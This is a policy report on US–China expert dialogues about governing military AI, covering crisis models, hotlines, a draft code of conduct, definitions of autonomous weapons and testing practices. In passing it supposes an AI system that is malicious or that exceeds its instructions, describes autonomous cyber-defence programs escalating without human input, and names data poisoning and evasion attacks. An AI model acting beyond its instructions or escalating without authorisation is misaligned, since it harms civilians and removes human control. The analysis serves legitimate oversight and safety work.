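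The Chinese entry, by the military lawyer Li Qiang, also suggests that lawyers could judge AI systems by analogy with two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state controls an armed group. Under "overall control", the state helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as paying for or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. A government whose AI system attacked without orders would therefore prefer "effective control", and the victim would prefer the other test.

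The American team also defines strategic stability, the term that had caused trouble in the nuclear dialogue. Its 2025 definition covers any rational incentive to start using military force, not only nuclear weapons, which brings it somewhat closer to the broad meaning the Chinese side had preferred.

### How a crisis starts and spreads

The dialogue's most detailed public discussion of a military AI crisis is an essay by Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings. It appears in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, with replies by Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow. Sisson separates governance, which makes a crisis less likely, from preparedness, which limits the harm if one happens.

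She divides a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can start with a technical failure or a government's action. She lists three kinds of technical failure. The first is an error in the AI model that engineers can identify, such as regularly mistaking fishing boats for warships. The second is an error they cannot identify, because nobody can see how the model reached its answer or because the AI is malicious. The third is a signal distorted by a natural event such as a solar storm.

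She lists four kinds of government action. A state may deliberately use an AI-enabled platform to disrupt another country's system, perhaps by flooding a sensor with false data. It may also deliberately destroy the system, by cyberattack or physical force. The other two are the same acts done by accident or without authority.

In the action phase, other states see only what the platform does. The effects may include dead civilians, wrecked infrastructure, lost military equipment or damage to the environment. The injured state then responds by repairing the damage, fighting the force it blames, or retaliating more widely. If it uses AI-enabled weapons in its response, those weapons can fail too and start the cycle again.

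The distinction between initiation and action is the weak point. In the earlier example of two navies in a strait, only the boat's owners can learn why it fired. Sisson's categories can help planners prepare for different kinds of accident, but the injured state cannot use them during a crisis unless it can learn the cause.

Some events fit both headings. In 2026, a chatbot's error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. The cause was technical, but the boarding would have been a deliberate decision by a government that trusted the chatbot's output.

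### Which dangers to deal with first

Sisson argues that the two governments need to agree on how to rank the dangers before they can choose which to govern, and she offers three methods. They could multiply the probability of an event by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. They could count the scenarios they foresee in which each type of platform might cause a crisis, but they would miss some. Or they could start with the technologies closest to use, which requires forecasts that soon go out of date. With any of these methods, they could also give priority to the events that would harm civilians most. Sisson sees no basis for expecting one method to work better than the others.

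Sun prefers a mixture. He would deal first with systems close to deployment and keep watching less mature ones, which may suddenly become usable. He also wants militaries to log errors by type, including decisions that differ sharply from what a system's makers expected. These records would gradually supply some of the data the probability method lacks, if militaries were willing to share them.

### Measures for each phase

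Sisson's essay describes the causes of a crisis but recommends no particular measures. Kahl's reply has eight. He does not assign them to phases, but most have a natural place:

| Part of the crisis | Kahl's measures |
|---|---|
| Technical failure | A joint list of the ways systems fail and of types of incident; an exchange of testing principles and documentation processes, without code |
| Government action | Shared definitions of dangerous acts, such as "intentional disruption of function"; notice of exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, with safety lessons afterwards; human authorisation for any use of weapons when forces meet in peacetime; a pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command |
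| Response | Standard procedures for communicating about unintended effects; protection of official channels against AI-generated fakes, with agreed ways to verify text and voice |

None of the measures deals directly with the effect phase, when civilians die. Sisson says preparedness should protect civilians, but neither she nor the people who replied to her propose anything like warnings to hospitals or help with repairs.

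The peacetime rule on weapons is the most concrete of the eight. In routine encounters, such as a fighter intercepting a patrol aircraft, it would require a person to approve any shot, even from an AI-enabled platform. It would have prevented the launch in the strait. It would do less in wartime, when both militaries have the strongest reasons to let machines act quickly.

Kahl also explains why verified limits on military AI are hard to agree on. Inspectors find it difficult to enforce limits on any technology with both civilian and military uses. AI makes this harder because the same software may run on civilian and military networks, and a drone with AI on board can look the same as one without it. Letting foreign inspectors look closely enough to tell the difference would expose military secrets. Kahl therefore favours measures that would benefit both sides even if they never reach a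 larger agreement.

Sun thinks it is often technically impossible to separate the nuclear and conventional uses of missiles and communication satellites that serve both forces, so governments should concentrate on working out in real time what a launch or a failure means. He would also let the degree of human control vary with the task. Reconnaissance and logistics systems might gradually run with no human in the loop, as long as people can trace afterwards what they did. Target identification in lethal attacks would need a human who either makes the decision or supervises and can intervene. Sun warns that the human's role is often symbolic, which matches Mysyshyn's concern.

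In a more political reply, Xiao describes the competition as a security dilemma, the political scientist John Herz's term for a situation in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the others feel less safe. She thinks the two countries have to rebuild some basic trust before confidence-building measures can work, while Kahl would begin with practical measures even though trust is still low. The dialogue itself slightly supports Kahl's view, since the teams produced glossaries and war games during years when, by their own account, trust was falling.

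Sun and Xiao also use "red line" differently. Sun means a type of military AI that nobody may use. Xiao means a sensitive area in which the two countries should not expect to cooperate, and she asks them not to keep enlarging it. The American glossary has no entry for the phrase.

Sisson accepts that her model leaves out the technical detail and the politics. She built it because most discussion was either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to be useful. She hopes it will help both countries "when the time is right".

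### Qi Haotian on competition and shared risk

Qi Haotian, a Peking University scholar on the Chinese team, wrote a chapter on military AI in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection that CISS published in June 2026. He argues that military AI increases both effectiveness and risk, and that the balance between them depends on the level at which armed forces use it.

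At the tactical level, AI speeds up intelligence work and links sensors to weapons faster. Mistakes at this level are relatively contained, though they can spread. Across a theatre of war, AI combines information from several services and helps commanders direct large forces. Qi fears that events could then move too fast for commanders, or that the software might "seduce" them into escalation.

At the strategic level, better reconnaissance could help the stronger state find and destroy the weaker state's nuclear forces. The weaker state might then think it had to use its weapons before it lost them. Qi does not think that leaving the launch decision to a human would solve this, because AI is present at many points in large systems of people and machines.

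He writes that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". He calls this worse than an ordinary security dilemma because each country wants to protect what it has and also hopes that the new technology will change the balance in its favour. This account is more pessimistic than Xiao's, since reassurance does little to restrain a rival driven by ambition rather than fear.

Qi still sees common ground. He points to the Pentagon's rule that senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and to China's repeated calls for military AI to stay under human control. He proposes regular official talks, a discussion of codes of conduct, and prompt communication after AI-related accidents. In the longer term he would consider limited exchanges on testing. Kahl makes similar proposals, which suggests the two teams agree more on practical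 steps than on the reasons for the rivalry.

### The proposals of September 2026

Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI* shortly before President Trump received President Xi in Washington in late September 2026. The paper pairs an American proposal by Sisson with a Chinese one by Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. The Straits Times noted that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

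Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to initiate an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country attacked might not be able to tell whether the attack was deliberate.

Jiang makes three proposals. The first is to set explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and to protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. The second is a shared definition of meaningful human control, without which the two countries could use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. The third is a dedicated military hotline for incidents involving AI.

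Sisson and Jiang would both bar autonomous attacks on nuclear command, and both are concerned about civilian infrastructure. Sisson's rule depends on who starts the attack, so a president could still order one and use AI to help carry it out. Jiang's red line on nuclear command also concerns autonomous attacks, so it wouldn't forbid an attack that a human had ordered either. Kahl's earlier pledge went further and would have ruled out any use of AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command. Sisson and Jiang differ more over what has to come first. Sisson's rule could start as a simple pledge by each government, whereas Jiang wants the two countries to agree on what human control means and to build a channel for emergencies.

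That agreement may take years. In his own policy brief in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang writes that researchers still need to study real military uses of AI to learn what meaningful human control looks like in practice. Negotiators would also have to reconcile the definitions in the two glossaries. A combined definition that required both confirmation before each strike and enough information to refuse the strike would be stricter than either side's current text, and probably less welcome to both militaries.

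Sisson's rule is also difficult to verify. A government that finds hostile code in its nuclear command network cannot tell whether a person approved the attack. The rule could even make an accident look worse, because if Beijing believed that only humans could start such an attack, it would have more reason to assume that someone in Washington had ordered the one it found. Washington would need a quick and credible way to say that nobody had, which is the purpose of Jiang's hotline.

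### A hotline in a fast cyber exchange

Suppose a defensive AI in one country notices suspicious traffic on a power company's network, traces it to a foreign server and disables the server. The server belongs to the other country's military, whose own defensive AI treats the loss as an attack and retaliates against the network responsible. Both responses take seconds, and parts of a city lose power before a duty officer has read the first alert.

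A hotline connects people, so it cannot prevent this exchange, in which no person took part. Jiang himself warns that automated exchanges may escalate too fast for humans to intervene. The line could still affect whether leaders then treat the blackout as an act of war. Jiang suggests that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

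The first government would have to find out what its own system did. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex AI system reached a particular recommendation. Someone would then need the authority to pass on the engineers' findings, and someone on the other side would have to answer and believe the message.

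Past experience makes the last two steps doubtful. The Straits Times cites Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, who notes that Chinese officials did not take American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". An American officer could send an explanation of the blackout within an hour and wait days for a reply.

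Supporters of a hotline can point to the Cold War. In the June 2026 Tsinghua collection, Dong Ting recalls that one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis took close to twelve hours to receive and decode. The two governments set up a direct line in 1963 and used it during wars in 1967, 1971 and 1973. Dong values the line for the hours it gave leaders before they made irreversible decisions, though she does not claim that it settled any dispute. She would like a similar pause when a fake video appears during a crisis. The Cold War line helped because leaders still controlled the pace of events, but in the blackout the software set the pace.

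The hotline would therefore work better alongside a rule like Sisson's. If the second country's system had needed human approval before it attacked a power grid, the exchange would have stopped after the first server went down, and the officer asked to approve the counterattack would have had a reason to call first. The rule would not cover every case, because a machine may not detect that the network it is about to attack supplies a hospital or a missile base, especially when, as Kahl points out, civilian and military networks can use the same software. In the policy brief, Jiang also calls for research on how weaknesses in private companies' systems might spread to nuclear facilities.

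Qi's chapter contains the most practical answer to Freeman's objection. He would use the channel only to find out whether an anomaly is real, local, spoofed or spreading, not to settle blame or end the crisis. The first message would follow a short template giving the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about who caused it, any signs of spoofing and the steps taken to contain it. In the blackout, the first country could report that its own defensive system had disabled a server at 2:00, that it had not yet identified the source of the original traffic, and that it had switched off automatic responses.

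A duty officer could send such a message without a political decision about guilt if the leadership had approved the template in advance, which is a demanding condition in the system Freeman describes. The message would also give an enemy useful information, such as which networks had failed. A government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message and call the attack an accident. The receiver would have more reason to believe the report if it matched the receiver's own records and if earlier reports on small incidents had proved accurate. To build that track record, the two militaries would have to use the line often before a serious incident. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

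The Trump–Xi summit produced an official version of the idea. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the US announced a communication channel for "SI incidents" (SI stands for superintelligence) in its account of the meeting. The agreement has no enforcement or verification mechanism, and the article treats it as a confidence-building measure, which also describes Jiang's hotline. The defensive programs in the blackout could be ordinary software, so an officer who reads "superintelligence" narrowly might conclude that the channel was not meant for them.

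## The draft code of conduct for AI-enabled military systems

Over two years, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) brought together Chinese, American and other experts, who produced a draft code of conduct for military systems that use AI. HD wanted a single document, whereas Brookings and Tsinghua settled for separate lists of definitions.

### The consultation

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue describes the participants as academics and former officials with backgrounds in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law. They were Americans, Chinese and an international delegation from Europe and Latin America, and they met in person and online.

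The work was under way by about 2020. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that when he joined the unofficial talks around then, soon after retiring from the Pentagon, the Chinese and American participants were writing shared definitions and a voluntary code on autonomous weapons. He did not name the convenor, but his description closely fits HD's project.

Some of the experts had attended the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where delegates defend their governments' public positions. HD wanted to find out whether a discreet group could agree on limits, and it concentrated on the countries with the most advanced military AI. It wanted to act quickly because it expected limits to become impractical once armed forces used these systems routinely.

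Armed forces have since moved quickly. According to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the Pentagon called in its January 2026 AI strategy for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. It foresaw AI agents working on everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

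### What the code was for

The consultation covered "weapons and related military systems with significant AI components", a category that is wider than autonomous weapons and would include targeting software such as Maven. The word "significant" is hard to apply, since many modern weapons contain some software that sorts signals.

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) wanted to learn whether the experts could agree on principles and limitations for AI-enabled military systems. According to its *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, they agreed that "considering restrictions such as those outlined" in the code could make the systems safer. They also thought this could make accidental or intentional use, and the escalation of a conflict, less likely.

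This wording is cautious enough that an expert who disliked a particular limit could still agree that governments should consider limits of that kind. HD's introduction to the code does not identify which proposals met resistance, or from whom. The draft shows that former officials from rival countries could produce a common document, but it is weaker evidence that they all supported each restriction.

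A government can adopt a code of conduct by announcing that it will follow the code, without the ratification or inspectors that a treaty may require, and can abandon it just as easily. No inspector or court would settle what a clause means, so the two militaries have to understand each clause the same way from the start.

### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

According to Shanahan, the experts realized how differently they defined autonomous weapons only after both teams had published their definitions. The two governments' official definitions show how large the gap can be.

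The Americans consider a weapon autonomous if it selects and engages targets by itself once activated, even if an operator can override it. China would prohibit only autonomous weapons that have all five traits listed in its 2022 paper for the UN talks, and would regulate the rest.

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. An officer might launch one over a valley to destroy any air-defence radar it detects. When its software recognises a radar, the drone dives at it without further command. One version has a radio link that lets the officer call off the attack, and the other has no link.

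| Chinese trait | Munition with a radio link | Munition without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes |
| Fully autonomous, with no chance to intervene | No | Yes |
| Impossible to terminate | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate | No, if it reliably recognises military radars | No, if it reliably recognises military radars |
| Evolves beyond human control | No | No |

Both versions are autonomous weapons under the American definition. Neither falls under the Chinese ban, even though nobody can stop the second version after launch. A lawyer might argue that a munition is indiscriminate if it cannot tell a military radar from an airport's, which would give it a fourth trait. The munition would still fall outside the ban because its software does not change in flight.

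The two governments also use their definitions for different purposes. The Pentagon's covers weapons that its policy governs, including ones it intends to buy. China's covers weapons it thinks should be banned, so it has reason to be narrow. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing a definition used to set policy with one used to propose a ban.

The difference in definitions would still have mattered a great deal for a code. If a clause barred lethal autonomous weapons from a crowded strait and each navy applied its own government's definition, the Americans would have to withdraw both versions of the munition. The Chinese could keep both without breaking the rule as they understood it, and each side could accuse the other of bad faith.

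The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), by the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako, criticises China's threshold as "remarkably narrow". Mako argues that the threshold leaves out weapons that could still fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and makes responsibility harder to assign when a human is only loosely involved. Chinese delegations describe their position as a balance between humanitarian principles and legitimate security needs. Mako adds that other major powers are also secretive about the autonomous weapons they are building.

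### How the UN talks handled the definition

Governments have argued over the same question for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that restricts particular weapons. A group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block a text.

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a dispute in the 2025 sessions over whether to characterise these weapons as "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word. Most states wanted to drop it, because whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and the word might exempt weapons that wound people or destroy property. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggested keeping the word but adding that a weapon is not excluded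 merely because it can be used without killing.

The other dispute concerned the verb "identify". India, Japan and Singapore thought a weapon should count only if it can identify, select and engage targets. They warned that without "identify", the talks might cover ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so the extra word could only narrow the scope.

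The December draft of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) kept all three verbs, covering systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It did not exclude a weapon just because a person had set the parameters for its targets. The ICRC (2026) called the characterisation in the July 2026 draft "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it.

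In the final session, the Dutch chair said the paragraph should be read in terms of what a system can do, regardless of its main function or its designers' intentions, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group. If officers locate a particular radar battery and send the munition against it, they have chosen the group themselves, and the weapon appears to fall outside the characterisation. The weapon falls inside if they set the munition to attack any radar in the valley, because the software then selects the targets.

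The loitering munition would therefore count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the UN text, with or without its radio link, because it can attack without human help. The American answer is similar. China joined the consensus without having to give up its list of five traits, because it could accept a broad description of autonomous weapons while still wanting to ban only a few of them. The UN paragraph is also only a working characterisation, which states can still revise.

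### The code and the rules states have accepted

The group adopted its report at the end of a session that ran into the early hours of 5 September 2026. The report covers the laws of war, prohibitions, human control, risk reduction and accountability. Some of its ideas resemble the HD experts' aims, but governments had been debating most of them for years, so the resemblance is not evidence of the experts' influence. The comparison does show how far governments were prepared to support the experts' aims.

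The HD experts discussed a broader scope than governments have accepted in the UN. The UN text concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so it excludes software that recommends targets to an officer, however quickly the officer approves them. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are closer in scope to the HD discussions. The Blueprint for Action from the Seoul summit (REAIM, 2024) covers intelligence, command, training and logistics as well as weapons.

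The UN report affirms that weapons must comply with the laws of war and restricts systems that cannot. Several states read this as a restatement of their existing duties. Türkiye put on record that "must" creates no new obligations and that references to control do not require a person to direct a weapon constantly. At a preparatory meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for additional prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. HD had been looking for limits that the leading military powers would accept, and those powers agreed to the UN text partly because it adds little to their existing duties.

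The HD experts argued for restrictions mainly on safety grounds, and the UN text became weaker on safety at the last moment. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among the states that insisted on changes. The final version omits earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. The chair's summary still lists a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. A commander could meet that requirement by knowing the weapon well, but the text no longer mentions the engineering qualities that make such knowledge possible.

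States have also accepted general language on human control. Under the US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, armed forces should use AI in their operations "within a responsible human chain of command and control". At the third REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, the Chinese delegation argued that weapons should "always remain under human control", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. These phrases are broad enough that an American commander who authorises a munition and a Chinese officer who can recall one could both claim to satisfy them.

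Support for the summit texts has meanwhile shrunk. China endorsed the declaration at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the Seoul blueprint a year later, which more than 60 countries, including the United States, supported. Hiebert writes that only 35 of 85 participating countries signed in Spain, and that neither the United States nor China did. A country that dislikes a summit declaration can decline to sign it, but in the CCW it can remove the sentences it dislikes. That is probably why both governments could accept the September report.

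In a UN General Assembly committee in October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Human Rights Watch counted 70 of the CCW's 128 parties in favour of starting them. At the review conference in November, the parties instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC called this a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible.

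### Did the testing talks grow out of the code?

HD later organised talks between Chinese and European experts with Tsinghua CISS, which gave more attention to confidence-building measures than to restrictions. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026) describes a scenario in which decision-support software mistakes civilian ships for military ones and the countries involved have no agreed procedure for contacting each other. The experts recommended slowing some AI-assisted decisions to leave time for human judgment. They also wanted defence and foreign-policy officials to attend future meetings as observers, which suggests they thought their work was not reaching governments well enough.

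The American side of the earlier talks went on to work on test and evaluation. Shanahan described the work on definitions and the voluntary code as a stage that led to this work, which involved many of the same people. The second stage produced the white paper that INHR and CNAS published in December 2024.

The organisations also describe the two projects in similar terms. HD wanted to know whether experts could agree on "principles and limitations" for weapons and related systems with significant AI components. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) describes the later project's goal in nearly the same words, but with "principles and practices for test and evaluation" in place of "principles and limitations". Both groups had American, Chinese and international delegations, and drew on former officials with military, diplomatic, intelligence and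 legal experience.

Neither organisation mentions the other's project in these descriptions, and the later group had a different convenor and a wider membership that included Indian experts and people from companies. Most likely, the participants and the agenda carried over but HD did not. The change from "limitations" to "practices" made the task easier, since a military can improve its testing without giving up a weapon.

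## Testing military AI: the INHR/CNAS white paper

In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper that recommends 22 practices for testing military AI. It covers how a military can find out whether its weapons work, and what it should tell other countries after one of its weapons kills somebody by mistake. Unlike the earlier code of conduct, it proposes no limits on weapons.

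### Who took part

INHR ran the dialogue with CNAS. *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), INHR's notice for a side event at the United Nations in Geneva, dates the dialogue to 2018 and lists several participants: Zhang Ling, a retired associate professor of China's National Defense University; Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy; Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET); Iben Yde, an international law specialist; and R. S. Panwar, an Indian lieutenant general. Eric Richardson, INHR's president, moderated.

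The white paper took nearly two years of discussion and revision. Russians attended earlier meetings, but CNAS does not list them among those who completed the text.

Two American participants spoke to DefenseScoop before the May 2024 meeting in Thailand, where their side hoped to finalise its testing standards. The article does not name the convenor, but the timing fits the INHR project. So does the group's plan to address biological weapons next, since INHR (2025) later presented recommendations on AI and biology.

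### The role-play

The Americans used several case studies and scenarios to show that principles alone would not help officers in a real incident. One was the exercise that the former senior US official described to DefenseScoop, in which nobody believes that an algorithm killed a rival's pilot by mistake. The organisers gave the two countries invented names such as Green-Land and Blue-Land.

The exercise turned the talks towards testing because the weapon's owners could not repair their credibility after the shot. Even if both countries had pledged to keep their weapons under human control, the dead pilot's government would still have had to guess whether someone had broken the pledge on purpose. A report written afterwards would do little to convince it, because a government covering up an attack would write the same one. But if the owners had explained before the shot how they tested the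 weapon, which faults they found and how they repaired them, the other side could have compared the excuse with that record.

### Why learned systems are harder to test

A system that learned its behaviour from examples is harder to test than an artillery fuse. Engineers understand the fuse's mechanism, so if it works at minus 30 degrees and at plus 50, they can expect it to work at 20. When a fuse fails, they can take it apart and find the broken piece. With a learned system, they can't assume it will work in conditions between those they tested, and they can't find a broken piece when it fails.

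The behaviour of such a system depends on its data. If testers show an image recogniser the same photographs it learned from, the score measures memory and reveals little about how the system will perform at sea. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out the Department of Defense's procedures for testing AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions, therefore requires an independent set of test data that shares nothing with the training material and that the developers never see. The set must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples.

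A neural network's logic is also hard to inspect. A reviewer can read the rules in conventional software, but a trained network stores what it learned in a very large set of numbers. A tester may see that it mistook a fishing boat for a warship and still not learn why. Engineers often correct such an error by training the model again on more examples, which can change its answers elsewhere. The manual also warns that, because training involves chance, the same data can produce different models on different runs, so testers cannot certify the training process by testing one model.

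Updates add to the work of testing. A jet engine that has passed its trials changes only through wear over the next month, but an AI model may get a new version every few weeks, and the old test results are then weak evidence about the new software. Some systems also keep learning in service, so two boats that started out identical could behave differently after a month in different waters. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that generative models change constantly, which has made the traditional "test now, deploy forever" approach obsolete.

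Besides jamming, which is an old problem, an enemy can try to defeat a learned system by putting false examples into its training data (data poisoning) or by finding a pattern that makes it misread an object (evasion). Random trials may never find such a pattern, because the attacker designed it to be unusual. The manual directs testers to include both kinds of attack. The white paper recommends independent "red teams", people who play the attacker.

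### The 22 practices

CNAS published a short version of the practices. The full wording appears in an unsigned document, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, which matches the CNAS list item by item. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Ten practices concern design and development, five concern deployment, and seven concern standards, incidents and confidence-building. They are easier to judge by subject:

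| Subject | What the practices ask for | How concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic conditions | Test data from conditions close to those expected in use; trials of rare and extreme cases; a stated role for simulation and a way to check it | Concrete |
| Whole system, whole life | Tests of the assembled system as well as its parts; new tests before each move to a different environment, until retirement | Concrete |
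| Human operators | Tests of whether people can really supervise the system in operations; results that reach commanders and civilian leaders | Partly: no measure of good supervision |
| Language models | Error limits for weapon control and critical decision support, set out clearly and checked in testing | Concrete in form, but with no figure |
| Legal review | Tests that let lawyers judge whether a system can comply with the laws of war | Concrete in aim, but with no method |
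| Catastrophic errors | A list of the worst possible errors, above all in strategic command, with ways to prevent, detect and correct them; red teams | Concrete |
| Incident investigation | Standards for investigating serious accidents | Governments "should consider" them |
| Publication | Release of testing criteria, doctrine and legal review procedures | A specific list, but voluntary |

The remaining practices are mostly general advice that officials could accept without making any immediate changes. Governments should consider what role the United Nations might play, draw on civilian engineering standards, and think about which practices could go into a binding agreement. Until they have more experience, they should follow the precautionary principle, which means using caution, pause and review when the effects of a new technology are uncertain.

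The experts agreed most firmly on matters where no government has to trust another. The word "must" occurs several times in the practices on design and deployment, which a military carries out by itself, but never in the seven practices on standards, incidents and confidence-building, where a state might have obligations to a rival.

Two events in 2026 show why testing whole systems may be the most useful of the white paper's technical practices. US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship after a chatbot's error passed through a second AI step into an intelligence report. Testing the chatbot alone would have measured how often it made such errors, but only testing the whole process would have shown whether an officer reading the finished report could tell where the claim came from. In the strike on the school in Minab, the old database record was already wrong before any targeting software used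 it. The white paper recommends including "external or pre-existing platforms" in tests and checking that data stays fit for purpose, which would cover such a record.

The practice on language models is stricter than it looks, because it requires the military to specify the "negligible limits" within which errors in weapon control and critical decision support have to stay. That is harder for a language model than for a radar, because the model does many different tasks and its reliability varies between them. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems, but because the range is so wide, a single limit for "the model" makes little sense, and a military would need one for each task.

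Testing operators is the least developed part. Under the practice, human commanders should remain responsible for targeting decisions, and trials should establish how far operators can supervise the system under operational conditions. The Pentagon manual is more detailed and has testers examine whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it behaves oddly, and react in time. Commanders also need to be told what the tests show, because they cannot tell when to distrust a system if they hear only that it "passed". Helmer et al. (2024), in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, a report from a panel at the Seoul summit on military AI, conclude that this communication will be key to decisions about using the systems.

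Legal review also depends on test results. A lawyer deciding whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians needs to know how often and in what surroundings it fails to do so. *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) argues that testing can help American forces use AI in line with the law of armed conflict. The white paper proposes that testers plan for the lawyer's questions from the start, which reduces the risk of discovering at the end that nobody collected the necessary data.

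### How many trials are enough

None of the 22 practices gives a number for how safe a system has to be or how many trials would show it. Both depend on the system, but the arithmetic relating them is the same for every system.

If a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and one result does not affect the next, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time. It solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

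To show that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a military needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,700 in total, and if two fail, about 6,300.

Even an error rate of one in 1,000 may be too high. At the first-day pace of the Iran war (over 1,000 targets), software that wrongly proposed one target in 1,000 would cause about one wrong strike a day, unless a person caught the mistake. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven that says the system has since supported 5,000 targets in a single day, which would mean five wrong strikes at the same error rate.

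The former senior official told DefenseScoop that in a dialogue session on acceptable error rates, a Chinese official asked for a much lower standard, a "75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether he would accept a 25 percent risk of an accident, he asked what that would cost and suggested "One dead American?" The American official thought the Chinese official might have been joking, but called the exchange "pretty contentious".

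Taken literally, that standard requires only 11 trials without a failure. A weapon that fails a quarter of the time has a 4 percent chance of passing 11 trials, below the 5 percent threshold, and a 5.6 percent chance of passing ten. Passing 11 trials is weak evidence of safety, since a weapon that fails once in every 20 uses would do so 57 percent of the time. The remark also left out the unit of risk. A 25 percent risk per shot is far worse than a 25 percent risk over a year of patrols, and the figure can't be compared with others unless the unit is known.

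The white paper sets no numerical standards for testing, which is defensible because a program that orders spare parts and one that fires missiles need different standards. But one military could run 11 trials and another 3,000, and both could follow all 22 practices and truthfully report that they had tested their weapons. The exchange of testing documents that Colin Kahl proposed would therefore help much more if the documents included the number of trials, the number of failures and the test conditions.

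### When the conditions change

The rule of three holds only if future uses resemble past trials. Suppose a navy tests the target recognition of an unmanned boat 3,000 times, with 2,970 trials in clear weather and 30 in heavy spray. Unknown to the testers, the boat misidentifies a vessel once in 10,000 encounters in clear weather and once in 50 in heavy spray. The testers have about a 40 percent chance of seeing no failures. If they see none, they would report a failure rate below one in 1,000, which would be correct for the mix of conditions they tested because the average failure rate for that mix is about three in 10,000.

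The navy then sends the boat, unchanged, to a strait in winter, where half of all encounters take place in spray. Its average failure rate rises to about one in 100, ten times the reported limit.

| | Share of encounters in spray | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1% | About 3 in 10,000 |
| Winter strait | 50% | About 1 in 100 |

Reporting results separately for each environment would have exposed the problem. Thirty trials in spray without a failure show only that the failure rate there is below about 10 percent. To show that it is below one in 1,000, the navy needs about 3,000 trials in spray, or 30,000 in total if ten kinds of conditions matter. The navy also may not know which conditions matter. Engineers can guess that spray will interfere with a camera, but a learned system might also fail because of fishing nets, low sun or an unfamiliar coat of paint.

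Simulation can supply large numbers of trials cheaply, and militaries will have to rely on it. But if the simulator renders spray badly, every simulated trial contains the same mistake, and running more of them won't correct it. Real trials can share a weakness too. For example, 3,000 images from one afternoon's video are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The white paper calls on militaries to state how far they will rely on simulation and how they will check it, especially for systems that an enemy will try to deceive.

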